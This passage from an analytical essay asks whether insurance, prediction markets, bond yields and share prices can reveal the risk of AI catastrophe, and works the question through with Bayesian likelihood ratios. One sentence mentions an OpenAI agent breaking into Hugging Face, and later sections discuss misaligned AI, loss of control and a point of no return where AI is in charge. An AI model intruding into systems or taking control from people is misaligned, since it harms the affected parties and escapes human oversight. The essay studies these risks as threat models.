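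The later record doesn't settle the argument either. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost insurers about $71 million, including legal fees. Trout and colleagues say that insurers' pricing had become remarkably accurate by the 1970s despite very little data, and that the US government has made a modest profit from its part of the scheme. But in 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at nearly $190 billion. An insurer could have been right to refuse unlimited cover in 1957 even if most reactors would run for decades without serious trouble.

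The risk of losing control of an AI system is harder to estimate than the risk of a reactor accident was. Engineers could divide a reactor accident into failures of pumps, valves and operators and estimate how likely each was, and the reactors then ran for years with little change. AI companies replace their models within months, and researchers still disagree about how a loss of control would begin. An insurer's refusal to cover loss of control is therefore even weaker evidence about its probability than the 1957 refusal was about the probability of a reactor accident.

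### Markets that price a question

In a prediction market, people trade contracts without an insurer. A "yes" contract pays $1 if an event happens, and its price is commonly read as the event's probability, so 20 cents means 20%. Each "yes" has a matching "no", and together they cost $1.

Kalshi, an American exchange, and Polymarket, which uses a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, are real-money prediction markets. Both have listed contracts on whether OpenAI will announce artificial general intelligence by a certain date. These contracts depend on what OpenAI chooses to announce, which may reflect its marketing and legal agreements more than its technology. They also don't distinguish between good and bad outcomes.

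Questions about AI killing everyone appear mainly on sites where nobody bets real money. Manifold users have bet play money on whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2030. Metaculus, whose forecasts of general AI featured in the studies of bond yields, has no prices. Its users submit probabilities and earn points for accuracy. When they put the chance of human-level AI before 2040 above 95%, they risked no money. The forecast may still be good, but the argument that investors have "skin in the game" doesn't apply to it.

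### A worthless "yes" and an overpriced one

A "yes" contract on human extinction, like the extinction claim in the first section's table, should trade near zero however likely traders think extinction is. Someone might still buy one hoping to sell it during a panic, but the price would then reflect traders' expectations of a panic.

Scoring forecasters instead of paying them doesn't solve this. If a forecaster gives extinction a probability $q$ and humanity survives, a common scoring rule awards $\ln(1-q)$ points, which is highest when $q$ is zero. Nobody awards points after an extinction, so a forecaster who cares only about the score should always answer zero.

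Contracts that take years to pay out have a different problem, which pushes up the price of a "yes". Suppose a contract on some survivable event pays out in ten years, the platform pays no interest, and government bonds yield 4%. A trader who is 99% sure the event won't happen would expect 99 cents from a "no" in ten years. But 67 cents in bonds would also grow to 99 cents, so the trader shouldn't pay more than 67 cents for the "no". This trader therefore has no reason to correct a "yes" price of 33 cents, despite thinking the event has only a 1% chance of happening.

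In general, if $q$ is the probability of "yes", $r$ the yield on bonds, $i$ the interest the platform pays on the value of the position and $T$ the number of years, the most this trader should pay for a "no" is

$$(1-q)\left(\frac{1+i}{1+r}\right)^{T}$$

The next table shows how high a "yes" can stay when its true probability is 1% and bonds yield 4%.

| Years until the contract pays | Platform pays no interest | Platform pays 3% | Platform pays 4% |
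|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 cents | 2.0 cents | 1.0 cent |
| 5 | 18.6 cents | 5.7 cents | 1.0 cent |
| 10 | 33.1 cents | 10.1 cents | 1.0 cent |

These figures are upper limits rather than predictions. On a platform without interest, the same trader would pay less than one cent for a ten-year "yes", and so wouldn't trade at any price between 1 and 33 cents. A few enthusiasts could set the price within that range. Play money doesn't remove the problem, because Manifold users who tie up their stake for years can't use it on bets that end next week.

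Kalshi began paying interest on both cash and open positions in 2024, at first about 4%. In 2025 Polymarket began paying 4% a year on selected long-running markets, most of them political. Interest helps a great deal with contracts of a year or two, but less with ten-year contracts, because either company can change its rate at any time and traders have to worry about whether the platform will last. A trader who wants 7% a year for taking that risk, and earns 4% from the platform, would still not bet against a ten-year "yes" priced at 25 cents or less.

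Paying interest does not make a contract on extinction more informative. A "no" pays in every future in which anyone can use money, so it is as good as a safe bond. On a platform that pays no interest, the "yes" could trade anywhere from zero to 32 cents, whatever traders believed. If the platform matches the bond yield, the "no" should rise to a dollar and the "yes" should fall to zero, again regardless of their beliefs.

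By contrast, prices of contracts on disasters that people survive overstate the probability, as insurance prices do. With γ at 2, traders who saw a 1% chance of the earlier example's 40% fall in consumption might pay nearly 3 cents for a "yes" contract that pays out $1 soon.

### Betting on warning signs

One way round the extinction problem is to trade on something that would happen earlier, such as an AI accident that kills 1,000 people. The winners could spend their money, and the contract could pay within a few years. If $W$ is the warning event and $E$ is extinction,

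$$P(E)=P(W)\,P(E\mid W)+P(\text{no }W)\,P(E\mid\text{no }W)$$

The market can supply only $P(W)$, the probability of the accident. If it gives a 10% chance of the accident within a decade, and researchers think extinction would follow in a fifth of such cases, that adds two percentage points to the risk of extinction. Someone who also thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction without such an accident first would add another 4.5 points, which no price on the accident could confirm or refute. The design therefore suits people who, like Cowen, expect a period of alarm before extinction, but is of little use to those who expect no warning.

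Bets on AI harm are also hard to word. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns of disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" for insurance, and a betting contract is open to the same disputes. Even OpenAI needed about a week to realise that its own agent had broken into Hugging Face. If patients die after a tired doctor follows bad advice from a hospital's AI, traders could argue for months about who caused the deaths.

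Others object that such a market might reward people for causing harm. In 2003 the American defence department planned a market on political events in the Middle East, and cancelled it a day after two senators denounced it as betting on terrorism. A large enough stake could tempt someone to stage an incident. Limits on the size of bets reduce the temptation, but they also reduce the reward for research that would make the price accurate.

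### Paying before the disaster

An exchange-traded version of Caplan's end-of-the-world bets, in which the optimist pays first, would be a bond, because one side would hand over money now and the other would repay it in ten years if anyone is alive. Its yield would depend on growth, inflation and the borrower's honesty as well as the risk of extinction, so it would face the same difficulties as the argument from interest rates.

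*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes a compulsory scheme in which the government acts as insurer of last resort and charges each AI developer an advance fee based on the risk it creates. Experts, including the developers' own staff, would estimate that risk. Because nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk afterwards, the scheme would use Bayesian truth serum, a method that rewards answers that are more common than the experts predicted.

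The method relies on the fact that people who hold an opinion tend to overestimate how many others share it, so an answer that is more common than people predicted probably contains information. The method doesn't need a payout, but it measures what experts believe, and they may all be wrong in the same way. Developers whose fees depend on the answers would also have a reason to agree on a low number. A fee set this way could be a sensible charge for risk, but it wouldn't be a market price, because nobody could profit by correcting it.

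### Compulsory insurance

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a scheme closer to the one for nuclear power. Developers of the most advanced models would be liable for catastrophes up to a limit, even if they had not been careless, and would have to insure that liability. Nobody else in the supply chain would be liable. The rule would also cover events that "easily could have caused" a catastrophe, so insurers could learn from those events before a catastrophe happened.

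Requiring AI developers to carry insurance addresses the problem that shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. It would also create a price for the risk of AI catastrophe, where none exists now. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that the insurer would carefully study how a catastrophe might happen instead of waiting for claims, because it would have a lot of money at stake and only a few clients. The paper also predicts that premiums would be high but that the leading developers could afford them.

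Competition could make the premium too low. Suppose the right premium is $50 million and five insurers honestly estimate it at $20 million, $40 million, $50 million, $60 million and $80 million. The developer buys from the first, which has underestimated it the most. A single pool owned by the industry, as in nuclear insurance, would avoid this, but one committee's estimate would then replace the competing judgments that are supposed to make market prices informative. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also warns that AI companies might press the insurer to charge too little.

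The limit on liability makes the risk insurable but causes a second problem. Like bankruptcy, it leaves a developer with no financial reason to prevent damage above the limit. An outsider who saw the premium rise could infer that a disaster costing billions or more had become more likely, but could not tell whether anyone would survive it.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, proposes making companies pay for near misses. Suppose an AI system does $10 million of damage in an incident that had a one-in-1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion. A court could add $1 billion in punitive damages, the expected cost of the catastrophe that didn't happen. Because insurers and shareholders would lose money on near misses they survived, liability premiums and share prices could begin to reflect even a risk of extinction. But the court would have to decide whether the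 chance was one in 1,000 or one in a million, an estimate that insurers have so far declined to make.

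## How far a calm market should change a forecast

Insurers can decline to put a number on an AI catastrophe. Anyone who cites a calm market against a forecast is relying on a number whether they state it or not. That number is the likelihood ratio: the chance of seeing the calm if the forecast is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the forecast is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, multiplies the odds one started with by this ratio:

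$$\frac{P(F\mid C)}{P(\text{not }F\mid C)}=\frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not }F)}\times\frac{P(C\mid F)}{P(C\mid\text{not }F)}$$

Here $F$ is the forecast and $C$ is the calm, meaning the relevant price has not moved in the predicted direction by more than its ordinary noise. Someone who initially gives the forecast a 30% probability has odds of 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43. A likelihood ratio of 0.3 lowers the odds to 0.13 and the probability to about 11%. A ratio of 0.95 lowers the odds only to 0.41 and the probability to about 29%.

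Both sides can accept this arithmetic, but Chow and colleagues disagree with their critics about the ratio. Chow's team called their interest-rate argument the best outside evidence on when transformative AI will arrive, but they also called it "only one model among a mixture of models" that people should consider.

### Would the price have moved by now?

Let $s$ be the chance that, if the forecast were true, traders' response to it would already have moved the price visibly. Let $f$ be the chance that something unrelated would have moved the price as much in the same direction. The market stays calm only if neither happens. If the two are independent, the likelihood ratio of calm is

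$$L=\frac{(1-s)(1-f)}{1-f}=1-s$$

A ratio of 0.3 therefore requires a 70% chance that the market would have reacted by now.

For that to happen, five conditions must hold. Investors with enough money must take the forecast seriously. They must be able to profit from being right. It must be clear which way the price would go, and the change must be large enough to stand out. The asset must also cover the years in question, so that traders have a reason to act now. Multiplying the chances of the five conditions gives $s$, provided each chance is estimated assuming the earlier conditions hold.

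The table works through four forecasts. All the numbers in it are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

| | Growth of 30% a year within ten years | A 10% chance of extinction by 2056 | Severe AI-enabled cyberattack on listed firms within two years | Serious psychological harm to millions of chatbot users within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price to watch | 30-year real yield | 30-year real yield | Shares of exposed firms | Shares of AI companies |
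| Traders know | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Being right pays | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| The direction is clear | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The size is visible | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| The horizon fits | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Chance of a visible move ($s$) | 0.44 | 0.004 | 0.15 | 0.005 |
| Likelihood ratio of calm | 0.56 | 0.996 | 0.85 | 0.995 |
| A belief of 30% becomes | 19% | 29.9% | 27% | 29.9% |

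A calm market counts most against forecasts of explosive growth. The predicted rise in yields is many percentage points, and a 30-year bond runs well past the decade in question. A trader who foresaw the rise could short bonds and spend the profit. Chow and colleagues estimated that traders could make $1 trillion in the Treasury market alone if rates were wrong. The direction in which rates would move is less certain, since in the model summarised at Marginal Revolution they fall as growth speeds up.

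Most of the disagreement is about whether traders know that explosive growth is coming. Someone who trusts markets enough to raise the probability of that step from 0.6 to 0.95 gets a likelihood ratio of 0.31, and their belief falls from 30% to 12%. Someone who sets the probability at 0.2 ends at 27%. An estimate of 0.2 makes sense if explosive growth depends on a discovery that nobody has made yet, because even the best-informed investor would have little evidence that it was coming.

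The extinction forecast is itself a probability, so the 30% here is the chance that this probability is correct. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that the risk of extinction by 2056 is 10%, and that otherwise it is negligible. Their overall estimate is then 3%. If every investor came to believe in the 10% risk, the 30-year real yield would rise by only about a third of a percentage point, which is easy to miss.

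The low numbers in that column may include the same doubt twice, since traders have little reason to study a question they can't profit from. This makes little difference, because even if every step except size were certain, the ratio would be 0.9 and the belief would fall only to 28%. Even someone who fully trusts traders' judgment would therefore learn very little about this forecast from bond yields.

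Suppose early signs led investors to raise the probability of the cyberattack from 5% to 30%, and that the attack would take 20% off the value of exposed firms. Their shares should then fall by about 5% compared with those of safer firms. A fall of that size over several months is easy to miss in one company but easier to see across a large group. The weak step is the assumption that investors would notice early signs, because attackers hide their preparations and share prices have mostly reacted to sudden accidents only after they happened.

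Psychological harm would have little effect on share prices even if investors saw it coming. If chatbots did $20,000 worth of harm to each of five million people, the total would be $100 billion. A company worth $1 trillion that had to pay for 2% of this would lose 0.2% of its value. Its share price could even rise, because a chatbot that people use compulsively may earn more money while harming them. Studies of users are therefore better evidence of this harm than share prices are.

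Multiplying five probabilities can easily give a small answer. Someone who gives every step 0.7 out of general caution gets 0.17 without any particular reason to think the market would miss the danger. Checking more than one price can also raise the chance of seeing a sign of danger. Fear of a cyberattack might show up in the price of put options or insurance but not in share prices.

### Naming the movement in advance

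Whoever counts calm as evidence against a forecast must say beforehand which price movement would count in its favour. This symmetry rule follows from the arithmetic. If the price does move, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{f+s(1-f)}{f}$$

Suppose there is a 10% chance that real yields would rise sharply for unrelated reasons. In the growth case, a sharp rise is then about 4.9 times as likely if the forecast is true, and seeing one should raise a 30% belief in the forecast to 68%. Before looking at the market, a person should expect a 22% chance of a sharp rise, which would take them to 68%, and a 78% chance of no sharp rise, which would take them to 19%. These average out at the original 30%, so the person cannot expect to become more sceptical whatever the market does.

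A useful commitment specifies the price, the size of the move and a deadline. For example, someone might say they will take explosive growth more seriously if the 30-year real yield averages more than 4.5% for three months before the end of 2027. Basil Halperin came close to this when he told interviewers that another percentage point on real rates would surprise and interest him.

Without a threshold, every rise in rates is easy to explain away. The 30-year real yield nearly doubled between the end of 2022 and July 2026, and central banks and government deficits may well account for all of it. But if they could account for any rise of this size, a low rate was weaker evidence to begin with.

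The rule also applies to people who fear AI. In the extinction case, someone who puts the probability at 30% should raise it only to 31% after a sharp rise in yields. If they argue that markets can't price extinction, they also shouldn't treat a crash in software shares as vindication.

Estimating $f$ from data is better than guessing it. Andrews and Farboodi did this with their random dates and by comparing AI releases with central bank meetings, technology conferences and Treasury auctions.

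### Three traps

Traders and forecasters read the same news, so someone who updates on both market prices and forecasts may count the same evidence twice. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) draws on AI companies' revenue, how much AI speeds up their engineers, and METR's measurements of the software tasks AI can complete. Investors can see many of the same figures. Suppose a new report is three times as likely to appear if a forecast is true as if it is false. The report should triple the odds that the forecast is true, raising its probability from 30% to 56%. If share prices then jump because investors have read the report, someone who triples the odds again will reach 79% without having learned anything new.

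Counting the same evidence twice can also make people too sceptical, for instance if they lower a forecast because of weak revenue and then lower it again because shares fell on the revenue figures. The share price adds evidence only if it reflects something traders know beyond those figures. Bond yields and Metaculus forecasts are not independent evidence either, since both may be responding to the same model releases. Andrews and Farboodi expected Metaculus to respond more slowly because it isn't a betting market.

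A calm market can also mislead because prices reflect what traders expect governments and companies to do, while many forecasts assume that nobody intervenes. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) illustrates the problem with the example of a board deciding whether to replace a chief executive. Suppose a company's shares are worth $80 under a mediocre chief executive, whom the board would keep. Under a bad one, they are worth $60 if he stays and $80 if the board is about to replace him. The board can't tell from a price of $80 which kind it has. If he is bad and the directors do nothing because they take the price as a sign that all is well, the shares turn out to be worth $60.

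Suppose there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe if governments do nothing, and traders think there is a 90% chance that governments will prevent it. Traders would price in a risk of only 2%, even though they agree with a forecaster who says the risk is 20% if nobody acts. An official who cited the 2% as a reason not to act would undermine that estimate, because it depends on traders expecting governments to act.

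In Bond and colleagues' model, traders know the company's true condition perfectly, but a decision-maker can learn enough from the price to act correctly only if their own information is fairly good. That information helps them tell a healthy company from a sick one that traders expect somebody to rescue. A government that wanted to learn from AI share prices would therefore still need to test AI systems itself. Bond and colleagues also suggest watching several securities, publishing what the decision-maker knows, and creating a contract that pays if the decision-maker intervenes. A contract on whether a government will halt the development of advanced AI would avoid one difficulty with bets on extinction, because the winners could spend the money.

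Acting on prices can also make them less informative. In *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, Bond and Goldstein (2009) argue that speculators may trade less on what they know if they expect the government to respond to the price. A trader who discovers a dangerous flaw and shorts the company gains little if the first dip in its share price prompts a regulator to have the flaw fixed.

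A share price can stay the same when investors see a greater risk of disaster, because it averages over all the futures they consider possible. A forecast of harm may concern only the worst of those futures. Suppose a share is worth $100, and investors then come to see a 10% chance that AI will ruin the company and a 10% chance that AI will double its value. Leaving risk aversion aside, the share is still worth $100. Options that pay only after a large fall would become more expensive, as long as investors expected someone to survive to collect the payment.

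### The AI Futures Project's November forecast

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They roughly mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

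Their main evidence was a METR report from five days earlier. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news account, says METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that its internal models' combined test scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about test difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. On those figures, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, because 80% of the extra 0.9 is roughly 0.7. Even the most aggressive version of the group's August model had put the chance of an effect that large by November at less than 4%.

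Share prices were weak that month and gave no sign that investors agreed. But traders had only a few weeks to assess the report, and the public version left out the specific evidence for one of its main findings, that growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration.

Bond yields had longer to respond to AI progress, but they bear on economic growth more than on what AI can do. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way, yet consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They regard 4% to 5% as a much more reasonable baseline. For faster growth, they argue, five assumptions all have to hold:

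- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI can produce.
- Somebody can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
- AI speeds up technological progress by automating research.

A person can therefore accept the forecast about AI researchers and still expect bond yields to stay calm. To see how the evidence should be divided, suppose someone gives the superhuman researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027. They put the chance of explosive growth within ten years at 50% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. Applying the ratio of 0.56 from the growth case gives these results:

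| Belief | Before counting calm yields | After |
|---|---|---|
| A superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 | 60% | 55% |
| Explosive growth follows, if it does arrive | 50% | 36% |
| Explosive growth within ten years, by any route | 34% | 22% |

Calm yields lower the growth forecast by about a third but hardly affect the forecast about AI research. The five-point drop is smaller than the ordinary disagreement among people who follow AI closely. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) also expects rapid progress but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

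The 60% forecast assumes no slowdown. Traders who accepted it but saw a 40% chance of a slowdown that would delay the milestone beyond 2027 would therefore price in a probability of only 36%. Lifland and colleagues call for such a slowdown, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

They call for it because they separately claim that companies are not on track to make such an AI pursue the intended goals, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put humanity in an extremely bad position. As Yglesias points out, the policy advice of people worried about AI rests on the risk of extinction. Calm prices are evidence against this harm mainly because they are evidence against such an AI arriving. If someone thinks a superhuman AI researcher would bring a 10% chance of catastrophe, and calm yields don't change that figure, then lowering the chance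 of its arrival from 60% to 55% lowers the overall risk from 6% to 5.5%.

Mowshowitz separates several dates that forecasters often treat as one, including when AI gains a given ability, when it changes the physical world, when people can no longer alter the outcome, when AI is visibly in charge, and when everyone is dead. Investors might notice the physical effects in company profits, but they could easily miss the point of no return, and share prices might even be rising at the time. Mowshowitz considers it unlikely but realistic that humanity will reach that point in 2027. A calm market is almost no evidence against this unless people would recognise the danger beforehand.

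### Where people start

People who start with very different forecasts will still be far apart after updating on the correct likelihood ratio. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that forecasts of what AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade run from 0.1% to 30%. Economists are mostly at the low end and technologists at the high end.

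Argument has done little to narrow the gap. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5% and the median expert 25%. After the two groups exchanged arguments, with rewards for predicting each other's answers, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5% and the experts' stayed the same. In a follow-up, 22 people who disagreed about AI each spent 20 to 80 hours studying the other side's case, and their forecasts didn't converge either.

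Asterisk blames weak arguments for how little people change their forecasts. People's starting beliefs come from a lifetime of evidence, almost none of it about AI, and weak evidence shouldn't move them far. Calm bond yields are also weak evidence. A likelihood ratio of 0.56 would lower the superforecasters' probability of explosive growth from 2.5% to 1.4% and the experts' from 25% to 16%, so the experts would still think it about eleven times as likely. Bringing the experts down to 2.5% would take a ratio of about 0.08, which means a 92% chance that yields would already have risen visibly if explosive growth were coming. That is hard to defend because the question runs to 2100 and the longest ordinary Treasury bond matures in thirty years.

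Past forecasts are a better guide to where to start. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI Futures Project’s scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%.

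These records are a reason to give the experts more weight on how fast AI will improve, and to allow for some delay in the AI Futures Project's dates. They are much weaker evidence about economic growth, because Moll and Imas accept the technologists' view of AI's abilities and still disagree with them about growth. They are weaker still as evidence about whether powerful AI would be deadly, because no forecaster has a record on that question.
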